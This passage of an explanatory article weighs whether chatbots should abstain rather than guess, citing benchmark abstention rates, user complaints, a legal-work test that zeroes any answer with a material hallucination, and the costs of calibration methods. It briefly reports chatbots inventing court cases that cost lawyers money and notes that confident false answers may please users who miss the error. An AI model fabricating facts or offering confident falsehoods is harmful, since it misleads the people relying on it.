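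Some users surely want a guess. Someone trying to remember the name of a film loses little if the first suggestion is wrong. But abstention rates on benchmarks exaggerate how often a more cautious chatbot would disappoint people. Jackson and colleagues kept only questions hard enough to need an expert, and they gave the models no search engine. Carbon withheld a full answer to over a third of these questions, but it would have much less reason to do so when someone asks for a recipe or the capital of Peru.

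Some evidence suggests that developers can sell cautious models. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as commercial products, and both declined to answer most of Epoch AI's questions when nobody told them to guess. OpenAI's collection of flagged conversations and the complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra show that users also object to errors they notice. This evidence is weaker than a trial in which people chose between a cautious and a guessing version of the same chatbot. Complaints also come only from people who noticed the mistake, and those who didn't may be pleased with a confident false answer.

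The objection is weakest where a mistake has serious consequences. The lawyers who paid $5,000 over invented court cases would have been better off with a chatbot that found nothing. Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work called Harvey LAB-AA, which it developed further with Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. Three judges check each document against a list of requirements and the source material. A document that meets every requirement still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. In a similar test with medical records, an answer must be complete and not contradict the record.

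A company that sells to lawyers helped build a test on which one serious falsehood reduces the score to zero. The test is better evidence of what professional customers need than of what the public prefers. Unlike an error penalty, the rule gives a model no advantage for declining the whole task, since that also scores zero. But the model has a strong incentive to leave out any claim it can't support.

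The amount of extra computation depends on the method. The study's consistency check took three calls to the model instead of one. Training a model to abstain, as Wei and colleagues did with their three-way reward, adds no extra calls when someone uses it, and "I don't know" takes fewer words than an invented explanation. Better calibration could even save some computation. Jackson and colleagues point out that poorly calibrated models use search and other tools unnecessarily and also fail to use them when needed.

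Companies also already sell models with very different running costs. According to 极客公园, Artificial Analysis' tasks cost an average of $4 each with GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 62 on the index, and $26.54 with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65. Even at triple the cost, Astra would be less than half as expensive as Fable 5.2. These are long professional tasks, though, and customers who pay that much for slightly better work may also pay for fewer errors. A free chatbot that answers millions of casual questions is much less able to afford a second and third call.
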